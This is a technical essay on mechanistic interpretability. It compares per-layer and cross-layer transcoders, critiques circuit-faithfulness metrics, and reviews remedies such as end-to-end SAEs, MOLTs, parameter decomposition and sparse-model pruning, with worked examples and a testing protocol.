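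By the same reasoning, the case studies are good evidence that a group of features matters and of the direction of its effect, but weaker evidence of exactly how it produces that effect. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By that logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The last digit changed in both cases, as the graph implied, but doubling the remaining digit predicted the new one only in the first case.

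### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Circuit benchmarks such as MIB keep only a circuit, replace everything else in the model, and score how well the model's output is preserved. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024) found that such scores depended heavily on the details of the replacement. Under a more precise method, two well-known circuits, one for the name-completion task IOI and one for completing Python docstrings, were much less faithful than had been reported.

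Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether these scores at least rank circuits correctly. They took published circuits and made many variants of equal size by swapping some components for others. Each circuit got a faithfulness score, based on the KL divergence from the intact model's output. They then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts, or, for the task of completing a later year, a valid answer. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better score does worse on the new prompts. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs of variants, depending on what replaced the excluded signals during scoring:

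| Replacement signals | IOI | Later year | Docstrings | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another prompt | 6.1 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Averages | 24.7 | 6.2 | 12.7 | 20.2 |
| Zeros | 19.5 | 53.4 | 18.6 | 33.8 |

With zeros on the later-year task, the score was no better than chance, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher did worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. Among pairs of circuits found by automated search methods, the score misranked 13.2–24.4%, depending on the method, even with signals from another prompt.

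Geng and colleagues attribute much of this to context distortion. The components that remain in the circuit receive inputs that never occur in normal operation, and a circuit can score well because it happens to suit those inputs. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 misrankings reversed. They had chosen these 100 cases, so we can't use the 96% to estimate how many misrankings context distortion causes overall.

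Their measure of behaviour has the problem too. It also replaces the excluded signals with those from another prompt, which favours that row of the table. Answer agreement and KL divergence can also differ for harmless reasons, such as near-ties between answers. The study tested parts of the original model, not transcoders, but the problem also applies to attribution graphs, because anyone who removes most of a graph's nodes and checks the output is running the remaining nodes on unusual inputs.

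### A test protocol

The first five steps test the local replacement model as a whole. The others test one claimed path.

1. Confirm that the two models agree when undisturbed.
2. Disturb both models by changing features that appear in the trace, at 10%, 50% and 100% of their activation. Add differences between unrelated real activations as a control. Include several layers and prompts like the one being traced.
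3. At every later layer, record the cosine and the ratio of lengths separately, with their spread across prompts. A single squared error mixes the two. Repeat the comparison on each MLP's own reaction, which leaves out what the residual connection carried forward.
4. Run the same test on a replacement with constant MLP outputs. The layer at which the real replacement stops beating it marks how far its predicted reactions are useful.
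5. Unfreeze normalization in the replacement, then attention in both models, and see which scores change. If unfreezing attention changes the original's reaction a lot, the graph leaves out something important.
6. Before intervening on a path, write down the features, the strength, the patching range and the expected sign and size of the effect. Otherwise it is too easy to search for a setting that works.
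7. Measure the effect at least two steps down the path, since the first step is nearly automatic. Test single features as well as groups, and start by setting them to zero. Report the weakest strength that has a clear effect.
8. Repeat the intervention on features of similar activation that the graph considers unimportant. If they change the output as much, the graph hasn't identified anything specific.
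9. If the explanation relies on a pruned graph, replace the excluded parts with signals from other prompts and with averages. Also replace random subsets of them, because errors in a full replacement can cancel. A circuit that does well under only one kind of replacement may simply suit that replacement.

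## Choosing between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

Paths through a CLT graph have fewer steps than paths through a PLT graph, so more of the traced influence reaches the prompt. This is an improvement if the missing steps only repeated the same features across layers, because the CLT then gives a shorter account of the same computation, but if the model computed something new in those steps, the CLT gives a wrong account of how it produced the output.

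### Chains of repeated features

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 in the PLT graph made up of only Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, features at layer 1 replaced the whole chain.

They call this repetition "amplification" and link it to the growth of the residual stream. As the stream grows, a concept written by an early layer makes up a smaller share of later layers' inputs, just as an early error does. For the concept to remain usable ten layers later, layers in between have to write it again. Per-layer transcoders need another feature for each repetition, whereas a single cross-layer transcoder feature can supply them all.

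The longer chain loses more of the explanation. At the completeness scores given earlier, 0.78 for the PLTs and 0.80 for the CLT, seven PLT links keep only 18% of the explanation, while a single CLT step keeps 80%. The loss is worse if one layer's dictionary never learned a Copenhagen feature, because the trace then stops at that layer's error node. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking.

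They also point out a drawback of the CLT in the same example. In the PLT graph, some Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, starting a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this chain, so if the original model has it, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

### Parameters and training compute

With $m$ features at each of $L$ layers and a stream of dimension $n$, both designs have $Lmn$ encoder parameters. PLTs have another $Lmn$ in their decoders, while a CLT has a decoder for every pair of layers, or $\tfrac{1}{2}L(L+1)mn$ parameters. The ratio of the totals is

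$$\frac{\text{CLT parameters}}{\text{PLT parameters}} = \frac{L+3}{4}$$

That is about 4 for a 12-layer model, 10 for 36 layers and 21 for 80 layers.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the training compute for two Gemma 2 models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports an actual training run on Llama 3.2 1B, which took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

| Model | CLT features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
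|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 million | 300 million | 136 |
| Gemma 2 2B (estimate) | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B (estimate) | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

By the ratio above, PLTs with the same 2 million features would take about 29 hours on Gemma 2 2B. The Llama CLT has about 20 billion parameters, many times more than the model it explains. Its training activations would have taken about 20 terabytes to store, but Draye and colleagues compressed them to around 4.

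Only a few features are active on each token, so software that skips the inactive ones saves most of the decoder's arithmetic. McDougall and colleagues found that this made computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, instead of with its square. The number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers, and they all have to fit in memory. Their release includes transcoders for Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the 270-million and 1-billion versions. Researchers who can't train a CLT for a larger model will often have only PLTs available.

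PLTs need more features for a fair comparison because their decoders are smaller. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues gave the PLTs four times as many features per layer. The CLTs generally had better replacement scores at a given sparsity, both there and on Llama 3.2 1B, but the PLTs were "not dramatically worse". Ameisen and colleagues likewise found CLTs better or about equal with the same training compute, depending on the measure. In vision transformers, Chatzoudis and colleagues found that the two performed very similarly as replacements for the MLPs.

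Lindsey and colleagues also tried the incremental CLT, a design that uses less compute. Each feature has an encoder and a decoder at every layer, and its activation at a given layer is the running total of what its encoders have detected up to that layer. This need not take more arithmetic than PLTs with the same number of features. On GPT-2, it did about as well as parameter-matched PLTs. With a direct linear connection added from each layer's input to its output, it did about as well as parameter-matched CLTs.

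The replacement score rises whenever paths get shorter, so a cross-layer transcoder can score better by skipping real steps in the computation. This weakness affects all the comparisons on language models.

### A toy network whose middle step disappears

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates such skipping in a network whose computation is known exactly. The network has two MLP layers with residual connections and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

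$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, $i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the stream.

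The researchers trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure none of its second-layer features activated. Eight first-layer features produced the whole reconstruction. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values. PLTs trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but their second-layer features read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

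An attribution graph from this CLT would have no error nodes and perfect scores. It would also show the inputs producing the answer directly, with no contribution from the XORs.

We can write a shortcut of this kind by hand, with one feature for each true combination:

$$i' = \sum_{\pm,\,\pm}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\big)$$

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the feature with two plus signs gives $2+2-3=1$ and the other three give 0. If either XOR is false, all four give 0. $i'$ equals $i$ for every input between −1 and 1, including fractional ones, so testing in that range cannot distinguish them. They can differ outside it. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the real network outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0.

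We can distinguish the real computation from the shortcut by setting $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to zero before the second layer reads them. For (1, −1, 1, −1), the real answer then falls from 1 to 0, while the shortcut still gives 1. A CLT graph with this shortcut would wrongly predict that the intervention has no effect.

### Why the sparsity penalty favors the shortcut

The CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained minimize the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which for one feature with activation $a_i$ is proportional to

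$$\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}\rVert\,a_i\big)$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $W_{dec,i}$ joins the feature's decoders for all layers into one vector. The norm of this vector grows with the square root of the number of decoders if they all have equal norm, so four decoders only double it. The tanh reduces the extra penalty further because it never exceeds 1.

Suppose that $s$ is the value inside the tanh when a feature writes to one layer. The table compares ways of writing to four layers:

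| Design | Penalty at $s=0.1$ | Penalty at $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| One feature writing to one layer, for reference | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| One feature writing to four layers | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| The same, with the four decoder lengths added instead | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Four features writing to one layer each | 0.40 | 3.05 |

At $s=1$, having an active feature write to three more layers adds 0.20 to the penalty, whereas activating three more features adds 2.29. A TopK dictionary doesn't penalize writing to more layers, because it limits only the number of active features.

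A shortcut usually needs more features in total than the real computation does, but the penalty depends on how many are active at once. To compute the AND of $n$ XORs in one step, the hand-written shortcut needs $2^n$ features, of which at most one is active on any input. The main limit is therefore the size of the dictionary, since two XORs take four features and 20 take about a million. The researchers accept that such lookup tables may be infeasible for much of what a language model computes, so the toy result shows that the training objective allows shortcuts but doesn't measure how often they occur.

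### Signs of collapse in language models

To look for the same tendency in GPT-2 Small, the researchers trained a JumpReLU CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer (layer 0) as at later ones. The PLTs, which were also trained jointly, had similar numbers at every layer. The difference therefore comes from the cross-layer decoders, not from the activations at each layer.

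However, a CLT would also produce this pattern by collapsing a harmless amplification chain, which removes features from later layers and leaves one near the start. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the CLT skipped real steps. The comparison is also uninformative for CLTs that keep a fixed number of features active at every layer. Zhuo and colleagues' design shares one budget of active features across all layers, so an imbalance could at least appear.

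In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts and added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. With per-layer transcoders, the total rose roughly linearly with depth. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. This result is more striking, but different teams trained the two dictionaries, so other differences between them may have contributed.

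Their most detailed case is the MIT software license, which Gemma-2-2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell". The PLT graph has two groups of late features that combine to give this answer. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The verb features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented license that the model could not have memorized.

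The CLT had no counterpart to the verb features. It had a feature for "sell", but this connected mainly to features at layers 0 and 1 that identified single tokens or were active on almost any text. A researcher would conclude from the PLT graph that general grammar produces most of the answer and memorization adds a correction, but from the CLT graph that the model looks the answer up.

The steering results favor the PLT account because they show that the verb features affect the original model's output on this text. But they don't establish that the model gets to "sell" the way the PLT graph shows. The researchers acknowledge that the model may use a lookup table and that the steps in between may be artifacts of the PLTs.

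### Objections and proposed changes

In an online discussion of the work, one reader asked for inputs on which the toy CLT and the network give different outputs, arguing that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that the test would be interesting but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two programs can multiply any numbers correctly using different methods, such as repeated addition and the method taught in school.

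The hand-written shortcut supports both positions. It matches the network's output on every input in the normal range, which is enough for someone who cares only about those outputs. But people usually trace a model to learn what would happen if some part of it changed, and the shortcut predicts those effects incorrectly.

Another reader objected that a single layer can compute the toy function, so it may not matter which circuit the CLT shows. Lange answered that the real circuit has two steps and that a CLT is supposed to reveal how the model solved the task. The same reader thought the license case might only show that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange replied that the training objective encourages such omissions and that more case studies were under way. This second objection stands for now, because we can't tell from one missing feature how common the problem is.

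The researchers' preferred remedy is for the penalty to use the sum of a feature's decoder lengths instead of the length of the joined vector. The penalty for writing to $N$ layers would then be about $N$ times the penalty for writing to one, rather than $\sqrt{N}$ times. They hadn't tested this, but a third reader who tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The change also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

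The penalty table suggests a reason. At $s=0.1$, adding the lengths nearly doubles the penalty for writing to four layers, from 0.20 to 0.38. At $s=1$, the penalty rises only from 0.96 to 1.00 because the tanh is already almost at its maximum. Applying the tanh to each layer's decoder separately and then adding the results would raise it to 3.05. That would remove the lower penalty for shortcuts, but also the lower penalty for harmless amplification chains, which is much of the reason to train a CLT.

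Another proposal would let each feature write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five layers, an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. A feature could still skip a step within its five layers, as in the toy network, but could not jump from the start of the model to the end. The researchers also suggest penalizing large differences in the number of active features between layers, although this could create spurious features for a layer that does very little.

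### Which one to use

PLTs are the better default for studying how the model gets from the prompt to the answer, for example whether it works out an intermediate result or recites something memorized. They take less compute to train and are available for larger models. Their graphs need some tidying, because a run of seven features for one concept is usually a single step. Grouping the run into one node makes the graph easier to read but doesn't recover what each link lost to error nodes.

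A CLT is more useful for finding which parts of the prompt mattered, or when error nodes prevent tracing the PLT graph back to the prompt. Direct edges from early features in the CLT graph are better read as showing that an input contributes to an output than as evidence that nothing happens in between.

Because the CLT training objective favors short paths and discourages intermediate steps, a step that appears in a CLT graph is fairly good evidence that the model uses it, but a missing step is only weak evidence that the model doesn't. For prompts such as "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Lindsey and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B activates "Texas" features on the way to "Austin", but also uses paths that go straight from Dallas to Austin. A CLT may well exaggerate the direct paths here, so it is a poor tool for judging how much each route contributes.

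It is worth running both when a conclusion depends on whether an intermediate step exists. If only the PLT graph shows the step, there are three things to check:

1. Compare the direction that the supposed step writes with the direction of the features before and after it. Similar directions suggest amplification, and nearly perpendicular ones suggest a new result, although a concept's direction can also drift between layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* proposes this as a simple diagnostic.
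2. Remove the step's direction from the original model's stream just before the next layer reads it. If the answer survives, the model didn't need the step, or something else replaced it. If the answer fails, the step matters, but this alone doesn't rule out amplification, because each repetition may depend on the previous one.
3. For each CLT feature on the direct path, measure how much of its decoder's length goes to later layers, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* does. A feature that writes mostly to later layers is the likeliest place for a skipped step.

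The second check is necessary even if the two graphs agree. PLTs can also reproduce a layer's output by the wrong mechanism, as the absolute-value example from the Transformer Circuits Thread showed. Both kinds of replacement model also became unreliable several layers after a disturbance.

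## Training replacements that pass on less error

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders learn to match MLP outputs on undisturbed text with few active features. This objective doesn't give more weight to errors that do more harm in later layers, or train the replacement to react correctly to errors in its input. Researchers have tried to fix these problems by changing the objective, the form of the replacement or the model itself. Several fixes lower the loss partly through compensation, which improves the output but can make a trace less accurate.

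### Training dictionaries on the model's output

An end-to-end SAE learns while inserted in the frozen model, and its objective is to preserve the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared three losses on GPT-2 Small:

$$L_{local} = \lVert a^{(l)}-\hat a^{(l)}\rVert^2 + \phi\lVert f\rVert_1, \qquad L_{e2e} = \mathrm{KL} + \phi\lVert f\rVert_1$$

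$$L_{e2e+ds} = L_{e2e} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat a^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\rVert^2$$

Here $a^{(l)}$ is the activation at the SAE's layer, $f$ holds the feature activations, and KL compares the predictions with and without the SAE. The constants $\phi$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each penalty. The last loss also penalizes any deviation that the SAE causes at later layers. These are the results at layer 6 for SAEs with about 40 active features per token:

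| Training loss | Active features | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 42.8 | 0.228 |
| End-to-end | 39.7 | 0.099 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 0.124 |

Giving the local SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much data didn't noticeably help. The end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

The improvement comes from moving the error into directions that affect the output less. Suppose the output is 100 times as sensitive to one direction as to another. A local SAE with an error of 0.1 in each direction causes a harm of $\tfrac12(100\times0.01+0.01)\approx0.5$. An end-to-end SAE with an error of 0.05 in the sensitive direction and 0.5 in the other halves the harm, although its squared error is nearly 13 times as large.

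When Braun and colleagues compared SAEs with similar loss increases, the purely end-to-end SAE had much larger errors at every later layer. The model reached similar predictions through different intermediate activations, so a trace through those layers might describe a computation the original model never performs. The SAE's features also varied considerably between training runs with different random seeds. Adding the penalty on later layers made the features much more consistent and brought the errors in the last layers close to those of a local SAE.

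I expect this penalty to matter more in a full replacement model. An end-to-end SAE learns to make errors that have little effect on the original later layers, but the same errors may have more effect on the dictionaries that replace those layers.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* offers a much cheaper version. Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs in the usual way and switched to a combined loss only for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5–10% of a typical training run:

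$$L = \tfrac12\big(\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Recomputing $\alpha$ for each batch gives the two terms equal weight, so the sparsity penalty from the first stage still has about the right strength. The short fine-tune removed 20–50% of the loss increase. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active features and took about half the time. It did worse at 20 active features, where training hadn't converged.

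Much of the error that fine-tuning removes seems to be simple. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the improvement, and a small linear layer or MLP after the SAE achieved about 60% of it. Adding those layers to an already fine-tuned SAE improved it little further. This fits Engels and colleagues' finding that a linear regression can predict part of an SAE's error.

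Lower loss didn't consistently give better features. On SAEBench, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved at isolating single concepts but got worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. Karvonen expects fine-tuning to improve circuit analysis but didn't test it. The GPT-2 transcoders described earlier are a reason for caution, because fine-tuning them on the output improved KL divergence but slightly lowered the replacement score.

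### Adapting the model to its dictionaries

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the SAE fixed and trained the model around it. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds a small trainable correction to each frozen weight matrix:

$$\hat h(x) = W_0x + ABx$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ have a small inner dimension, so they add few parameters. Training them minimizes the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. In the error recursion, the training leaves the SAE's new error unchanged but changes how later layers respond to it.

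With one SAE inserted, training on 15 million tokens closed 30–55% of the loss gap in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, leaving an increase in loss of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. Most of the improvement came on tokens where the loss was already low, so the method may not help much on tokens where a trace is least reliable.

The gains were larger with several SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B. Adaptation lowered the model's total loss from 3.55 to 2.45 nats with three SAEs, and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. The adapted model with three SAEs had a lower loss than the unadapted model with one.

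The trace then describes the adapted model, not the original. If a later layer has learned to correct an SAE's error, the trace may include that correction as part of the computation, although the original model had no error to correct. Dictionaries trained together on the output learned similar corrections in the four-layer model.

Penalizing deviations at every layer would limit this compensation, since large errors could no longer build up in the middle layers and cancel at the end. But a layer could still correct errors from the previous layer, so the test of restoring the original layers a few at a time is still necessary.

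### Replacing features with linear transforms

A transcoder's form limits how well it can react to errors, whatever its training objective. Within a region where the same features stay active, its Jacobian is

$$J_{TC} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\,e_i^{\top}$$

where $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of feature $i$. Each term has rank one, so 50 active features give a Jacobian of rank 50 at most. The transcoder cannot react at all to a small change perpendicular to all 50 encoder vectors, although the MLP might.

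This also limits the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians. If $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ are the singular values of the MLP's Jacobian in descending order, no matrix of rank $k$ can have a cosine with it above

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}s_i^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}}$$

With 4,096 equal singular values and $k=50$, the limit is 0.11. Real singular values are unequal, so the limit is higher in practice, but more training cannot remove it.

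Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace the features with whole linear maps, only a few of which are active on any token. They call the result a MOLT:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x$$

The first factor determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly. The product $U_tV_t$ is a low-rank matrix that acts on the input, so the direction a transform writes depends on that input, whereas a transcoder feature always writes in the same direction. Ten active transforms of rank 64 can give a Jacobian of rank 640, which raises the limit in the example above from 0.11 for 50 features to 0.40.

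The researchers got the best results with a mixture of ranks. For every transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32. As with a transcoder, they trained the transforms to match the MLP's output and penalized activity. They scaled the penalty for each transform by the size of its matrix.

On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, even the smallest MOLTs had lower reconstruction error at a given number of active units than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The largest transcoders had about 10 million features. Their improvement seemed to be levelling off, though the researchers acknowledge that poor tuning may be the reason.

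In the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*, the Jacobians of MOLTs had a substantially higher cosine similarity to those of the real MLP than the Jacobians of transcoders with the same number of active units. The similarity fell as transcoders grew but was more stable for MOLTs. This may help explain why larger dictionaries responded less accurately when Ameisen and colleagues perturbed that model.

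However, counting active units favours MOLTs, because a rank-64 transform has about 64 times as many parameters as a transcoder feature. Ten such transforms are a much larger explanation than ten active features. The comparisons matched the total number of parameters, but not the number active on each token. A fairer test of simplicity would match both.

MOLTs also make attribution graphs more complicated. A transform has no fixed output direction, so the researchers use SAE features as the nodes and label each edge with the transforms that contribute to it. Some labels add little information, such as a "France" transform connecting a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. But the method could make error nodes more informative, because part of an SAE's error at one layer can be written as a sum of feature–transform pairs from the layer before. The researchers suggest that some of these pairs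 may represent concepts too rare for the SAE to learn. They haven't yet shown this or reported how a model performs with MOLTs at every layer.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition avoids fitting a new function to each layer. Bushnaq and colleagues divide each of the model's weight matrices into many rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

$$W_l = \sum_c U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^{\top} + \Delta^l$$

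With every piece present, this is exactly the original matrix. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), looks for pieces of which only a few are needed on any input. A separate network estimates how important each piece is at each token, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. Training then weakens the pieces by random or adversarially chosen amounts:

$$m = g+(1-g)\,r, \qquad 0\le r\le1$$

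Each piece is multiplied by its $m$. A piece with $g=1$ stays intact, while one with $g=0$ can have any strength from nothing to full. The training loss combines five requirements:

- The predictions must survive random choices of $r$.
- They must also survive choices of $r$ that an optimizer makes to do as much damage as possible.
- The importance values should be small.
- Each piece should be important on few inputs, which discourages pieces that combine unrelated computations.
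- The remainder $\Delta^l$ should be small.

Testing many partial removals exposes errors that cancel when pieces are removed together. Suppose two pieces add 3 and −3 to a logit. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both could pass as unimportant in an ordinary pruning test. Removing only one changes the logit by 3, so VPD has to count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on their four-layer, 67-million-parameter model, decomposing all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. With all the subcomponents at full strength, the loss was 2.72 nats, close to the original model's 2.71. Randomly weakening the unimportant ones raised the loss to 2.84, and keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised it to 2.94.

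At the same sparsity, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, though not less than the best transcoders trained on the model's output. VPD's loss hardly depended on the insertion protocol, partly because the random weakening used in training covers many combinations of intact and altered layers. The decomposed model also keeps the original architecture and nonlinear functions.

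VPD's pieces were also less likely than transcoder features to split as the dictionary grew. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in a version eight times larger, while the figure was 2.7% for a similar comparison between VPD decompositions. But VPD was less reproducible across random starts than ordinary transcoders. The average cosine between its best-matching vectors was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained on MLP outputs.

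The adversarial test revealed a larger problem. The researchers let an optimizer choose the damaging removals for progressively longer and measured the KL divergence from the original model:

| Optimization steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. Removing the supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore destroy the predictions when an optimizer finds the right combination. One explanation is that thousands of tiny effects mostly cancel when pieces are removed at random, but an optimizer can select the ones that push in the same direction.

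Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, because an adversary with enough freedom could exploit harmless interference between mechanisms and make a correct decomposition look wrong. They limit this by making the adversary use the same set of choices for a whole batch of text, but it is still unclear how strong the adversary should be.

VPD also doesn't remove linearization error. The edges in its attribution graphs are gradients multiplied by activations and importance values, so they are first-order estimates of one piece's effect on another.

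### Training a model with fewer connections

Another option is to train a model that needs no replacement. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero. They pruned these models on narrow tasks, keeping as few nodes as possible while preserving performance. The remaining circuits were smaller than those from ordinary models and looked easier to interpret.

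There is no dictionary here, so there is no reconstruction error to pass on. But pruning is itself an approximation and can cause the context distortion described earlier. A replication on small models reproduced the main result for two simple pronoun tasks, with weaker results for predicting question marks. It also gave several reasons to doubt that the pruned circuits matched the models' own computations.

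One test used a nonsense task in which the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can evidently build a new mechanism from parts already in the model, as well as uncover an existing one.

The pruned circuits also generalized differently from the model. In another task, the model chose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The pruning data contained only pairs of names with different genders, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name worked equally well. Many pruned circuits used that shortcut and gave the right answer almost no probability when both names had the same gender, while the full model gave it an average probability of 0.81.

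In another circuit, an attention head that normally focused on the name attended equally to every token. The pruned model still succeeded because it kept only signals that were strong at names and weak elsewhere. Some nodes changed meaning after pruning.

These results are evidence against the pruning method, not against training sparse models. The replication also replaced removed activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Pruning under many partial removals, as in VPD, would be a stronger test. Even a faithful circuit would explain only the sparse model, which may solve a task differently from an ordinary model.

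### What layer-by-layer quantization does differently

Quantizing a model one layer at a time causes the same build-up. Standard methods can already calibrate each layer on inputs altered by quantizing the layers before it. *Quantization Error Propagation* (QEP, 2025) also changes the target. It fits each layer so that its output on the altered input matches the original layer's output on the original input.

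Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, writes the corrected weights, before rounding, as

$$W^* = W+\alpha\,W(X-\hat X)\hat X^{\top}(\hat X\hat X^{\top})^{-1}$$

The columns of $X$ and $\hat X$ are the original and altered inputs, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a single input with a weight of 2 has fallen from 2 to 1.9. The uncorrected layer outputs 3.8 instead of 4. Full correction raises the weight to about 2.105, which restores the output to 4.

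The method lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, in 53 of the 60 combinations of model, base method and precision in the QEP results, by Guo's count. The seven failures were all at two bits, where the models were nearly useless with or without the method. With three-bit weights, half-strength correction reduced Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 10.88 to 7.90, a drop of about 0.32 nats in average loss. Full correction was slightly worse, at 8.17, which the QEP researchers attribute to overfitting.

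Guo also disproved their claim that the correction can never increase the final error. An inherited error and a new rounding error sometimes cancel, so correcting only the inherited one can increase the total. In two small models, Guo found that this cancellation was far too weak for the correction to increase the error on the calibration text. But on new text, the correction increased the error of up to 12 of the 48 weight matrices in Pythia-160M.

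Choosing the correction strength by the whole model's loss carried a similar risk. In Guo's tests on Llama-3-8B, this did 0.021 nats better than choosing it layer by layer on the text used for the choice, but 0.008 nats worse on other text from the same source and 0.075 nats worse on a novel. Researchers who tune dictionaries on the model's output should therefore also test them on text from outside the tuning data.

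The comparison is useful for dictionaries, but the goals differ. A compressed model only has to give good outputs, so it doesn't matter if layer 10 repairs an error from layer 9. In a trace, that repair would be a false step. Layer 2 of the toy model, which adds $h^2/2$ to the stream, shows the choice of targets when an earlier error has lowered its input from 2 to 1.9:

| Target for the replacement at layer 2 | It adds | Stream afterwards |
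|---|---|---|
| The original layer's output on the altered input | 1.805 | 3.705 |
| The original layer's output on the original input, as in QEP | 2 | 3.9 |
| Whatever restores the original stream | 2.1 | 4 |

Only the first target trains the replacement to respond as the original layer does. It gives the least accurate stream of the three, but the remaining error comes from layer 1 and the original layer's normal response to it. Training transcoders on altered streams with this target would prepare them for the inputs they receive in a full replacement model, without training them to compensate for earlier errors. None of the work on dictionary methods described above tests this approach.

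### Comparing the remedies

A short fine-tune is the easiest remedy to try when tracing an existing model, as long as errors at later layers don't grow and the dictionaries still pass the tests of mechanistic faithfulness. MOLTs and VPD address the mismatch in mechanism more directly, but the evidence for them covers much less of a large model.

| Remedy | What it improves | Cost | Main open problem | Largest model tried |
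|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAEs | Errors that affect the output | 2–3.5 times the training time | Later layers may compute the answer differently | Gemma-2-2B |
| End-to-end SAEs with a penalty on later layers | The same, with more normal later activations | Similar | Behaviour with many dictionaries at once | GPT-2 Small |
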